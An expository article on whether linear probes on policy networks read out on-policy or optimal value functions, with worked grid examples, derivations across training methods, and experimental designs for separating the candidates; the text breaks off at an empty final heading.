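# On-policy value or optimal value: what a probe reads out of a policy network

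## Value functions, policy networks and linear probes

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, a value function gives the amount of reward the agent can expect from each situation onward. Many agents are built without one. A policy network takes in an observation and outputs probabilities over actions, but no estimate of expected reward. Yet researchers can often recover a number that behaves like a value by fitting a simple linear formula, called a linear probe, to the network's internal activations.

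In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements and learn by imitating demonstrations. The models' training loss has no term for reward, progress or success. The researchers used 1,400 recorded attempts at manipulation tasks, some successful and some not, to fit probes that predict from a single moment how the attempt will turn out. They then compared moments from the same task and the same time step, so the probes could not rely on differences in task or timing. Probes on the model Pi0.5 ranked the more promising moment higher in about 92% of pairs, and in 50% with shuffled labels.

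Zhang and colleagues call this signal "value-like" and do not claim it is strictly a value function. Their caution is right, because several different functions would pass the same test. The signal could track the return this network will get, given its mistakes, or the return an optimal agent would get from the same state. It could also be something cruder that correlates with both, such as closeness to the goal.

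### Return, value and the two Bellman equations

The definitions are those of the field's main textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives a compact version of them. A state s is a description of the situation complete enough to fix the odds of whatever happens next. A policy π is a rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The return is the sum of all later rewards, each shrunk according to its delay:

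G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted sum of 10.

The on-policy value V^π(s) is the expected return from s if the agent follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows π, so V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) weighted by the policy's action probabilities. The difference Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is the advantage of an action, which measures how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. V^π depends on both the policy and the state. Santana gives the example of a state with three paths, whose returns are 5, 10 and −5. The state's value is 0.5 under a policy that follows them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and 7.5 under a policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

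The optimal value V*(s) is the expected return from s if the best possible policy acts from there on, and Q*(s, a) again fixes the first action. Each of the two state values satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of its successors:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · E[r + γV^π(s′) | s, a]

V*(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV*(s′) | s, a]

E is the average over the environment's possible responses, and s′ is the next state. The equations differ only in that the on-policy equation averages over the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes them, while the optimal equation takes the maximum over them. Because π does not appear in the optimal equation, V* is the same for every network that faces the same task with the same discount factor, however well it plays, whereas V^π can change with every training update. The Bellman residual of a set of numbers is the amount by which they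 fail to satisfy one of these equations.

The on-policy and optimal value functions can assign very different values to states and still rank them in the same order. Santana gives the example of a five-by-five grid in which one special square gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to the far edge, another gives a reward of 5, and bumping into the boundary gives a reward of −1. Under a random policy, the 10-square is worth less than 10 because the agent lands next to the boundary and keeps hitting it. Under the optimal policy, it is worth 24.42 because the agent keeps returning to collect the reward. Both functions still rank the 10-square above the 5-square. Telling the functions apart by order alone requires states that they rank differently.

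### An example: the square beside the pit

Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, there are no other rewards, and γ = 0.95. If the goal square itself has value 1, a square d steps from the goal has optimal value 0.95^d. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) uses the same convention for its maze experiments.

Square A is two steps from the goal, along the edge of a pit. On each of these two steps the policy moves toward the goal with probability 0.9 and slips into the pit with probability 0.1, which ends the episode with a return of 0. Square B is three steps from the goal in a safe corridor, and there the policy makes no mistakes. Then:

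- V*(A) = 0.95² = 0.903 and V*(B) = 0.95³ = 0.857
- V^π(A) = (0.9 × 0.95)² = 0.731 and V^π(B) = 0.857

The best possible agent would rather stand on A. This agent is better off on B.

This example works only if the policy itself causes the slip. If slippery ground made every agent fall into the pit one time in ten, the optimal policy would be affected too, and V*(A) would also be 0.731 unless there were a safer route.

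The on-policy value of A comes from applying the Bellman equation twice. The square between A and the goal has a value of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 under this policy, so moving forward from A has an action value of 0.95 × 0.855 = 0.812. Slipping into the pit has an action value of 0, so the value of A is 0.9 × 0.812 = 0.731. The advantage of moving forward is 0.081 and that of slipping is −0.731. Weighted by the policy's own probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, these sum to zero, as advantages always do. Substituting the optimal values into the on-policy equation at A gives 0.903 on one side and 0.812 on the other, a residual of 0.09.

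At A, the step forward has the highest value under both Q^π and Q*, so checking only which action a probe ranks highest there can't show which function it follows. A junction one step from both A and B is more useful. The turn toward A is worth 0.857 under Q* but 0.694 under Q^π, while the turn toward B is worth 0.815 under both, so the two functions rank the turns differently. States where the candidate functions give different rankings are called discriminating states. They become rare as a policy gets good, and for a policy that never errs, V^π and V* are the same function.

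### Policy networks and critics

A policy network passes its observation through hidden layers to produce one score per action, then converts the scores into probabilities. In the example's safe corridor, the policy outputs "forward" with probability 1 whether the goal is three steps away or thirty, even though the values of those two squares are 0.857 and 0.215. The output can therefore be perfect without containing the value. If the hidden layers contain the value anyway, we need to explain why in terms of what training favours.

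A critic, or value head, is a network or an output that developers train explicitly to predict return, usually the on-policy return. Actor-critic methods train a policy and a critic together, often on top of shared layers. In the model from *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models* (2024), the policy output computes scores for all actions from a shared encoding of the observation. That encoding has no information about any proposed action, so the critic output must also take in an encoded candidate action. It then returns a single number, the estimate of Q for that action.

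When a policy and critic share layers, training the critic encourages those layers to represent value. Decoding value from them is therefore weak evidence that a network trained only to act would represent it too. For example, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studies an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles, and its value probe is trained to predict the output of the agent's critic head.

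### How researchers fit and score a probe

The recipe is short, and *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) sets it out for robot policies. The experimenter freezes the network, runs it on many observations, and stores the activations of each layer together with a label for the quantity of interest, the probe target. The probe is then a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

ŷ = w·h + b

Here h is the activation vector of one layer, and the experimenter chooses w and b so that ŷ comes close to the label y. The network's own weights do not change.

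Activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and an ordinary regression with that many free weights can fit noise in the sample. Ridge regression reduces this overfitting by minimising the squared error plus a penalty, α times the sum of the squared weights. Fang and Rajan, whose network had 512 activations per layer, first gave all activations the same mean and spread. They tried ten values of α between 1 and 10,000 and kept the one that did best in five-fold cross-validation, which fits on four fifths of the training data and checks on the remaining fifth, repeating until each fifth has been used once for checking. They then tested the probe on tasks not used in the fitting.

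The usual score for a numerical target is R² on such held-out data:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average label. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe no better than always guessing the average gets 0. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) applies the same formula to nonlinear probes. A bad enough probe scores below 0, and this does happen. It depends a good deal on what the experimenter holds out. For Pi0.5, Zhang and colleagues report an R² of 0.74 on new attempts at familiar tasks and 0.55 on unfamiliar tasks. On a different benchmark, RobotWin, the vision features of the same model went from 0.87 to −0.85, although the rank correlation between prediction and label stayed slightly positive at 0.11.

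Ranking accuracy measures whether a probe puts values in the right order, regardless of their scale. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses two forms of it to study language models that act as agents. In a small grid, top-1 accuracy is how often the probe gives its highest score to the best of the four moves. In WebShop, a simulated online store, pairwise accuracy is how often the probe scores the better of two clicks higher. Order is more useful than scale for distinguishing V^π from V*, because a probe's free slope and constant can absorb differences in scale or offset between the two value functions, but not cases where they rank two squares in opposite orders.

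These scores don't establish which function a network contains, because the experimenter picks the target. An experimenter can fit one probe to V* and another to V^π from the same activations, and both may do well because the two targets rise and fall together on most squares of most mazes. Some of the score may also have little to do with the network. In Zhang and colleagues' data, even random projections reached an R² of 0.39 on unfamiliar tasks, so probing studies need controls.

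The word "value" also covers different targets, sometimes within one study. In the grid, Luo and colleagues label each move with minus the length of the shortest remaining path to the goal, on the part of the map the agent has uncovered so far. They say that this is a distance and does not depend on the policy. In WebShop, they average the final rewards from 40 continuations played by the model after each click, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate of Q^π. Zhang and colleagues label each moment in a successful attempt with 0.99 to the power of the number of steps left, and every moment in a failed attempt with 0. They use the same recordings and labels for all the networks they compare, so the labels are noisy samples of V^π only for the policy that made the recordings. The networks include CLIP and DINOv2, image encoders that choose no actions and therefore have no on-policy value, yet they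 still reach an R² of 0.51 on unfamiliar tasks.

### The candidates

Apart from V^π and V*, three further quantities could produce a value-like readout.

A short-horizon value uses a smaller discount factor than the one in training, and this change alone can reverse a ranking. With γ = 0.5 instead of 0.95, the on-policy value is 0.20 for square A and 0.13 for square B, so the nearer square, A, ranks higher despite the pit. The ranking switches at γ = 0.81, which equals the probability of getting past the pit twice. A probe that ranks A first may therefore reflect either V* or a short-horizon on-policy value.

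The network may also track the value of a proxy reward, one that agrees with the intended reward in training but differs elsewhere. If the goal was always in the top right corner during training, a reward for reaching that corner would give the same values as the intended reward on every training map. Only a map with the goal elsewhere could distinguish the two. One way to look for a proxy reward is to infer it from behaviour, and *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an attempt on 200 gridworld runs by the language model gpt-oss-20b. Preferences over states, fitted to the model's own moves, predicted held-out moves with 29.2% accuracy before the model's written reasoning and 45.2% after it. The same method recovered far more structure from the moves of an optimal planner. The model's low accuracy figures could mean that it pursues some other reward, but they are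 equally consistent with it pursuing the intended reward erratically.

The last candidate, a distance feature, is not a value at all. On a grid without diagonal moves, a square two to the side and two up from the goal is four steps away but only 2.83 units in a straight line, while a square three to the side is three steps and three units away. V* is therefore higher at the second square, even though the first is closer in a straight line. Fang and Rajan compared the two measures across a whole grid and could decode the version built on straight-line distance more accurately than V* itself. In the Sokoban study, the value probe was probably reading out the number of squares the agent would still step on, which almost determines the value in that game. This count is closer to V^π than straight-line distance is, because it depends on the route the agent will take.

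The table gives each candidate's verdict on the two squares. The distance row assumes that both paths to the goal are straight.

| Candidate | Square A | Square B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy value V^π | 0.731 | 0.857 | B |
| Optimal value V* | 0.903 | 0.857 | A |
| Short-horizon value (V^π with γ = 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.13 | A |
| Value of a proxy reward (reaching the corner) | as V^π or V* while the goal is in the corner | as V^π or V* while the goal is in the corner | no difference until the goal moves |
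| Distance feature (minus the straight-line distance) | −2 | −3 | A |

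## What each training method gives a policy network reason to represent

Training pushes a network to represent a quantity only if doing so lowers the loss. Whether representing a value function lowers the loss, and which value function, depends on the training method.

### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the network's weights in the direction that raises the policy's expected return. The network's score for an action is called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

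π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Raising the logit z_a slightly raises the probability of action a in proportion to π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of every other action b in proportion to π(a)π(b). Multiplying each change by the value of its action and adding up gives the training signal on that logit:

π(a)Q^π(s, a) − π(a) Σ_b π(b)Q^π(s, b) = π(a|s) · [Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)]

The term in brackets is the advantage. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) derives this result for a policy stored as a table, with a separate logit for every action. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the full gradient, which also multiplies the signal by how often the policy visits the state.

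At square A beside the pit, the step forward has probability 0.9 and advantage 0.081, so the signal on its logit is +0.073. The slip has probability 0.1 and advantage −0.731, so its signal is −0.073. If both action values were 5 higher, the state value would also be 5 higher, so the advantages and the update would stay the same.

Real algorithms don't have the exact action values, so they use the returns of sampled attempts instead. A single update then depends on the state's value, because in a state with a value of 100 every sampled action gets a large push. These pushes cancel on average, because a constant multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own actions. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) uses the same cancellation in its proof. The state's value therefore adds noise to the updates.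 Many algorithms subtract an estimate of V^π to reduce this noise, but a separate critic can supply the estimate.

The network doesn't need the state value to compute its output either. Suppose two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.8, and the network divides these values by a temperature of 0.1 to get logits of 10 and 8. The softmax gives the first action a probability of 0.88. Adding 5 to both values raises the logits to 60 and 58 but leaves the probability at 0.88.

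The update depends on the difference between action values under the current policy, including the effects of its mistakes. At the junction near the pit, the gradient therefore favours the turn toward B, although the best possible agent would go to A. This disagreement fades if training succeeds. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, with exact gradients, the gap between a tabular policy's value and the optimal value shrinks at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of updates, provided the starting distribution covers every state. The proof does not extend to neural networks, where changing the weights for one state also changes the output for others.

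### How much a network could throw away

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) works out the smallest representation that still permits the best policy. In its example, an agent inspecting parts on an assembly line sees the specifications, the parts on the line and the part up for inspection, and accepts or rejects that part. The smallest sufficient representation has two codes, one for "accept" and one for "reject". An optimal inspector's expected return depends on how many parts are left, which the two codes do not encode.

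Gradient descent doesn't minimize the size of the representation, though, and a layer with hundreds of activations can hold many more than two codes. There is also a reason to expect some value-like information, since a network that must handle unfamiliar mazes has to compare the branches at a junction somehow, and comparing their lengths involves most of the computation needed for value. It needs no such comparison in a corridor with one way forward. If value appears for this reason, it may be a by-product of comparing actions and need not be equally accurate everywhere.

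### When logits do contain action values

Without further constraints, the size of a logit gap is weak evidence of the size of a value gap. The optimal policy takes the best action with probability 1, and a softmax approaches this only as the gap between logits grows without limit. A value difference of 0.01 would eventually produce the same near-certainty as a difference of 10.

Entropy regularisation changes this. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and the algorithm rewards the policy for keeping some spread, with a temperature τ that sets the size of the bonus. If the return includes the bonuses from all future steps, the optimal policy has an exact form, which Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, write as:

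π*(a|s) = exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / τ)

V*(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q*(s, a) / τ)

In these two equations, Q* and V* are "soft" optimal values, which count the entropy bonuses as reward. They can rank states differently from the ordinary optimal values, since having four equally good moves adds τ log 4 to a state's value. As the temperature approaches zero, the bonuses vanish and V* becomes the ordinary maximum. Much fine-tuning of language models replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The same relation then holds for the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference policy's.

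Taking logarithms shows that each logit equals Q*(s, a)/τ plus a constant that can differ between states. Schulman and colleagues describe policy-gradient methods with entropy regularisation as solving for the optimal action values "up to an additive constant". *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) identifies this constant as the only degree of freedom that the policy gradient does not determine. Soft Q-learning fits the action values directly, and its gradient has an extra term that determines the constant.

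Suppose the two actions from the softmax example end the episode, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and τ = 0.1. The soft value of the state is 1.013. The 0.2 difference between the actions can be recovered from the log-probabilities, but the log-probabilities would be the same if both rewards were 5 higher.

An analyst who also has the rewards can work out the missing constant. In the example, the reward minus τ times the log-probability is 1.013 for either action. Nachum and colleagues prove that the discounted sum of the same quantity along any path to the end of an episode equals the soft V* of the starting state. The policy's outputs along a full path and the rewards therefore determine the soft V*, even if no single layer represents it.

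This holds only if the policy is optimal. If training stops early, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the calculation gives 1.036 for the first action and 0.920 for the second. The logits then imply a value difference of 0.085, but the true difference is 0.2. Nachum and colleagues also prove the converse, that only the soft-optimal policy and its value function satisfy the relation for every state and action. The same restriction applies in *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017), where policy gradients and soft Q-learning give the same result in expectation when "trained to optimality".

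A common variant, which adds the entropy bonus only for the current step and leaves future bonuses out of the return, leads to on-policy values instead. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for a tabular policy, wherever this algorithm converges, the logits equal Q^π/τ plus a constant for each state, where Q^π is the ordinary on-policy action values. If the bonus is small, these values also come close to satisfying the optimal Bellman equation, so the two kinds of value are hard to tell apart. O'Donoghue and colleagues say the formula is unlikely to hold exactly for a neural network, though it may hold approximately.

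### Sharing layers with a critic

A critic that shares layers with the policy directly trains the network to represent V^π. A typical combined loss is the policy loss plus a coefficient times the critic's squared prediction error, and both terms train the shared layers. The critic's target is the current policy's return, discounted at the training discount factor and including future entropy bonuses if the algorithm counts them. If the critic head is a single linear layer, a linear probe on the layer beneath it can recover the critic's predictions.

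The coefficient c affects how strong this pressure is. Schulman and colleagues found that c = 0.5 worked well across environments for A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm. Making A2C match soft Q-learning exactly at their usual temperature would have required c = 100, and learning was unstable at that setting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that when the critic's loss dominates, the shared layers can become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy.

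Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, show that predicting value can require information that choosing an action does not. They compare two levels of the video game Ninja that open with equivalent scenes on different backgrounds. The best first move in both is to go right. A standard agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, for a reward of 10 at the goal. With γ = 0.95, the values of the opening scenes would be 2.92 and 0.77. The critic can only predict this difference by recognising the level, for example from the background colour, which doesn't help in choosing the move. In a shared network, a value probe may pick up the same cue and then fail on new levels.

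Separate networks don't always remove the critic's influence. In Phasic Policy Gradient, one of the algorithms Garcin and colleagues study, the separate policy network has an auxiliary value output, and a periodic training phase uses this output to train value information into the policy's layers. Raileanu and Fergus instead train their policy network to also predict advantages, because earlier attempts with fully separate networks had learned very poorly, which they attribute to sparse and noisy policy gradients. A second version of their method also penalises the policy network if its features reveal which of two moments in an episode came first. This discourages the network from encoding how many steps are left, so a value probe should do worse on it.

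Separating a policy network from the critic doesn't necessarily leave it with less information about value. Garcin and colleagues studied PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, on Procgen, a set of video games that includes Ninja. They estimated how much information the features contain about the return the agent goes on to receive. Compared with shared layers, this quantity was 37% higher in a separate policy network, which had no value loss, and 41% higher in a separate critic. Their measure also detects nonlinear relationships, so the result doesn't show that a linear probe would improve by the same amount. Features such as the position of obstacles may also be informative about return without being a value estimate.

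### Q-learning, imitation and optimal-action labels

Q-learning trains the network's outputs to be action values, and the agent picks the action with the highest one. The target for each output is the next reward plus γ times the highest output in the next state. Because the target uses this maximum, it trains the outputs toward Q* whatever policy collected the data. SARSA, a related method, uses the output for the action the agent actually takes next, so it trains toward Q^π. If the slips at the pit occurred only because the agent explores at random, Q-learning would still train toward a value of 0.903 for square A, while SARSA would train toward 0.731.

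In a Q-network whose last layer is linear, each output is already a linear readout of the last hidden layer, and the largest output is the network's estimate of V*. Schulman and colleagues note that the values Q-learning produces in practice are very inaccurate, so this estimate may be poor. Some versions of Q-learning add up several observed rewards before taking the maximum. Nachum and colleagues object that rewards received after a non-optimal action don't relate to Q*, so a network trained this way may learn values between the optimal values and those of the policy that gathered the data.

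In imitation learning, the loss doesn't depend on reward and is lowest when the network gives each action the same probability as the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator chooses by a softmax over its own action values, the network's logits will match those values up to a constant, but a demonstrator who follows fixed habits gives the network no values to copy.

If a value-like feature develops anyway, it would more plausibly reflect the demonstrator's value than the network's own. Suppose the demonstrator never slips at the pit and the imitator slips one time in ten. Every demonstration that passes square A reaches the goal, so a feature that tracks progress through the demonstrations would fit the demonstrator's value of 0.903. The imitator's own value of 0.731 depends on mistakes that never occur in its training data. The robot models that Zhang and colleagues probed also learned from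 demonstrations, so the same could be true of them.

Labels of optimal actions, for example from a solver, contain even less information. A solver may compute Q* to find the best move, but the label records only which move was best, not how much better it was than the alternatives. The minimal representation from the assembly line example applies directly here. On a grid with four moves and one best move per square, four codes would be enough.

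### The co-state argument

For continuous control, where an action is a quantity such as a force, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that an optimal recurrent policy may hold the gradient of V* in its hidden state, the memory it carries from one moment to the next. The gradient gives the change in value for a small change in each state variable. In optimal control theory it is called the co-state, written λ.

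The argument starts from equations of motion of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the action. The agent pays a running cost q(x) + ½uᵀRu, so V* is now the lowest expected remaining cost. The best action balances the cost of acting now against its effect on future cost, which gives:

u* = −R⁻¹g(x)ᵀλ, with λ = ∇V*(x)

Adding a constant to V* leaves its gradient unchanged, so the action is unaffected, just as with the softmax.

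A one-dimensional case shows why this matters for probing. Suppose the action sets the velocity of an object at position x, and the running cost is ½x² + ½u². Then V*(x) = ½x², the co-state (the gradient of V*) is x, and the best action is −x. Positions 2 and −2 have the same value, but their best actions are opposite. If the hidden state equals the co-state, a linear probe recovers the gradient perfectly, but a linear probe for V* gets an R² of 0 on positions spread evenly around zero, even though the policy is optimal.

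Leeftink and colleagues also show how a network could carry the co-state λ forward in time. Along an optimal path, its rate of change is a linear function of λ plus a term that doesn't depend on λ. Some recurrent networks, including modern state-space models, update their memory in the same form, so their hidden state can be a fixed linear transformation of the co-state. LSTMs and GRUs, two older and very common designs, don't update their memory this way.

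The exact result holds only under strong assumptions. The action must enter the equations of motion linearly and have a quadratic cost, the other costs must be smooth, and V* must have a gradient along the path. The policy must observe the full state. Its update weights must match the terms of the optimal equations, and its memory must start at the correct co-state, although developers normally start it at zero. With partial observations, the result is exact only for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. In that case the hidden state is a fixed matrix times the best estimate of the state, so if the matrix is invertible, a linear probe can't distinguish a co-state from ordinary state tracking. In theory an optimal policy can have this structure, but in the experiments of Leeftink and colleagues, training on reward alone mostly did not produce it.

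The table lists what each method's loss encourages a policy network to represent. The entries are predictions about training pressure, and a network can represent more than its loss requires.

| Training method | Predicted candidate |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no shared critic | Differences between on-policy action values; no pressure toward V^π |
| Policy gradient, entropy bonus on the current step only, after convergence | Q^π up to a constant for each state |
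| Policy gradient, entropy counted in the return, at the optimum | Soft Q* up to a constant for each state |
| Policy gradient, layers shared with a critic | V^π at the training discount factor |
| Q-learning | Q*, and V* as its maximum |
| Imitation | The demonstrator's choices; any value is more likely the demonstrator's |
| Labels of optimal actions | The best action; no value required |
| Recurrent continuous control, at the optimum and under the co-state assumptions | The gradient of V* |

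### Features that fit many value functions

Even when a prediction in the table is correct, a probe may not show it. Suppose a network has two activations near the pit. One equals V*, and the other equals the expected return the policy loses by slipping, which is 0.172 at A, 0.095 at the next square and 0 at B. A probe with weights 1 and 0 on these activations recovers V*, and one with weights 1 and −1 recovers V^π, both with a perfect R².

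Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to expect such features in a good representation. They look for a limited set of features from which a linear formula can approximate the value functions of all policies, and they judge a set by its error on the worst-fitting policy. They reject the goal of a single feature equal to V^π, which would fit one policy perfectly, because a representation should serve a broader purpose, such as control. For one method that alternates between evaluating a policy with a linear formula and improving it, they prove that the representation's worst-case error bounds the final distance from V*, a guarantee that fitting a single value function does not give.

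Checking a finite set of deterministic policies is enough to find the worst-case error. If the aim is a low average error instead, the best features are the principal components of the value functions, the few patterns that account for most of the variation among them. Weighted sums of these patterns may closely approximate V^π, V*, and the value functions of policies the network has never followed.

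The problem remains if the reward is changed. For a fixed policy, the value function is linear in the reward, so the value function for any reward is a weighted sum of the value functions for rewards placed on single states. Features that span those value functions can also fit the value of a proxy reward, even one not used in training.

Bellemare and colleagues describe which features would be useful and train networks on value functions to obtain them, but they don't show that a network trained only to act learns the same features. Even without such training, a linear probe on a wide layer can fit many functions. If the activation vectors for a set of states are linearly independent, some linear probe fits any labels on those states, even random numbers. A five-by-five grid has only 25 squares, far fewer than the number of activations in a typical layer, so a perfect fit to V* on one such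 grid would be almost no evidence of what the network represents.

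## How an experiment can tell one value function from another

A probe approximates whatever target the experimenter trained it to predict, even on mazes outside its training data, so a good fit to V* doesn't show that the network computes V*.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a probe on a language model can be accurate either because the network encodes the property or because the probe itself has learned the task. A flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a layer that preserves all the information in the input. Probing for a value function adds another difficulty, because the candidate functions often have almost the same values.

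### Why the candidates are hard to separate

As a policy improves, the pairs of states that V^π and the optimal value function rank differently disappear before the policy stops making mistakes. In the pit example, V^π is higher at square B than at square A only while the chance of slipping is more than about 2.5% per step. At 1%, A is worth 0.885 under the policy and 0.903 under optimal play, both above B's 0.857, so the order of these two squares no longer distinguishes the two value functions.

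Mistakes can also imitate a shorter horizon. Suppose the policy takes the best route but has a 10% chance of falling into a pit on every step, wherever it is. The on-policy Bellman equation then becomes:

V^π(s) = 0.9 × 0.95 × V^π(s′) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.855 × V^π(s′)

This is also the equation for the optimal values of an agent with γ = 0.855. A square d steps from the goal has value 0.855^d in both cases, so V^π at γ = 0.95 and V* at γ = 0.855 are the same function, and no probe can distinguish them on this task. In general, a failure chance of ε per step reduces the effective discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ε). The equivalence is exact only if the risk is the same on every step and failure ends the episode with a return of 0. If falling cost the agent 1 point, squares far from the goal would have negative on-policy values, whereas optimal values on this map are never negative.

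V* at the original γ of 0.95 is also hard to rule out. Both 0.855^d and 0.95^d fall with distance from the goal, so they rank all squares identically. They differ only in the shape of their curves, and a linear fit between them has an R² of 0.98 on squares one to ten steps from the goal. The R² drops to 0.90 on squares one to thirty steps away, so larger mazes make the two easier to distinguish.

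Checking whether the probe scores the optimal action highest is a weak test, because the action values of a policy that is far from optimal can also be highest for that action. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, assembled 155 deterministic tasks from Atari games, Procgen levels and gridworlds, and enumerated every state to obtain exact values. They computed the action values of a policy that moves completely at random. Always taking the action with the highest such value was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks, including 80 of the 95 that PPO solved within five million steps.

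Laidlaw and colleagues generalise this property into the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps an agent must search exhaustively before random playouts are enough to identify the best next action. In tasks where that number is small, a network could act optimally by ranking actions by how well random play would go after each one. A probe that picks the optimal action might therefore be reading the random policy's values rather than the optimal values. The result covers only deterministic tasks and concerns the choice between actions in one state, so the random policy's values may still rank states wrongly. The 15 tasks that PPO solves even though the property fails are better suited to a test based on best actions.

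### Using states where the candidates disagree

In a small task, an experimenter can compute V* by applying the optimal Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing, and V^π by doing the same with the network's own action probabilities. Comparing the two identifies the discriminating states.

The computation has to keep the agent's mistakes apart from the environment's randomness. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained recurrent networks to steer a hidden automaton, a machine with a handful of states that moves whenever it receives a symbol. The agent earns a reward if the machine ends in an accepting state. It chooses the symbol with probability p at each step, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The best achievable chance of success from machine state q with r steps left is:

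V(q, r) = p · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − p) · meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

Here δ(q, a) is the machine's next state. The equation gives an optimal value even though it contains an average, because the average covers only the steps that the agent doesn't control. Replacing the maximum with an average over the trained agent's choices would give V^π. Allchin replaces the maximum with an average over random choices to get the value of random play. On a task where the number of 1s must end up even, random play reaches 67% of the optimum.

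If the training set includes states where the candidate value functions differ, a probe learns whichever function it is fitted to on those states. It is better to fit one probe on states where the candidates agree and read it where they differ. In the pit example, V^π and V* give identical labels on squares whose route to the goal avoids the pit, so fitting the probe on those squares can't bias it toward either one.

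A reading near 0.73 at square A would then support V^π. A reading near 0.90 would be weaker evidence for V*, since any feature that tracks path length and ignores the pit would also produce it. A probe may also extrapolate badly to squares unlike those in its training set, so the experiment should check that the pattern holds across many squares with different risks. Experimenters can also construct test states. In the comments on *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, by Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, one reader suggested moving the paddle in Pong so that it misses the ball by a growing margin, to see whether the readout changes as expected reward would.

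Neuroscientists faced the same problem with dopamine neurons, which seem to signal errors in reward prediction. Niv, Daw and Dayan (2006), in *Choice values*, list three values that such a signal could use when an animal faces two options: the average of the two weighted by choice probability, the value of the better one, or the value of the one the animal will choose. These are all equal if the animal always takes the better option. Morris, Nevet and colleagues (2006), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons encode decisions for future action*, recorded from monkeys choosing between images with known chances of reward, and the monkeys often took the worse image. If a monkey picks a 0.75 image over a 0.25 image three times in four, the average is 0.625 and the better option is worth 0.75, but on trials where it picks the worse image the chosen option is worth 0.25. The firing followed the value of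 the chosen image, which Niv and colleagues took as support for SARSA, the on-policy method. Roesch, Calu and Schoenbaum (2007), in *Dopamine neurons encode the better option in rats*, found that the firing followed the value of the better option, which fits Q-learning. Bellot, Khamassi and colleagues (2013), in *Which Temporal Difference learning algorithm best reproduces dopamine activity*, simulated the algorithms on the rat task. None matched both the behaviour and the firing, and a value function fitted the firing better than a prediction error did. In later monkey recordings, Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2016), in *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards*, found responses that also depended on the unchosen option, so the signal may not use any of the three values that Niv and colleagues listed.

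### Changing the policy and keeping the task

Making the policy worse lowers V^π but leaves V* unchanged. At an earlier checkpoint, when the agent still slipped one time in five, the on-policy value of square A would be 0.578 instead of 0.731, while the optimal value would still be 0.903. If the readout at A rises over training along with the agent's returns, V^π is the better explanation. The experimenter has to fit each checkpoint's probe on states where the candidate value functions agree, because fitting it to that checkpoint's own returns would train it to predict V^π.

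An early checkpoint may also lack the features that any value readout needs. In one of Allchin's tasks, the agent must make a binary number divisible by three. A weak training algorithm reached 51% of the optimum, close to random play, and a probe for the machine's state beat always guessing the most frequent state by only 0.02. With five times as much training, success rose to 95% of the optimum and the probe's margin rose to 0.34. If a value probe had failed on the early network, the failure would not have been evidence for or against either value function. The comparison therefore needs checkpoints that perform worse than the final one but already represent the task.

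Noisy copies of a policy are easier to make. The experimenter leaves the network unchanged and replaces some of its chosen actions with random ones. This lowers the copy's return. But if the network has no memory, the same observation still produces the same activations and the same readout, however much noise follows, so the readout can't reflect the drop in return. Noise does let the experimenter reach states that the policy normally avoids. To label such a state with V^π, the experimenter must switch the noise off and let the original policy continue from there.

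### Fitting competing targets

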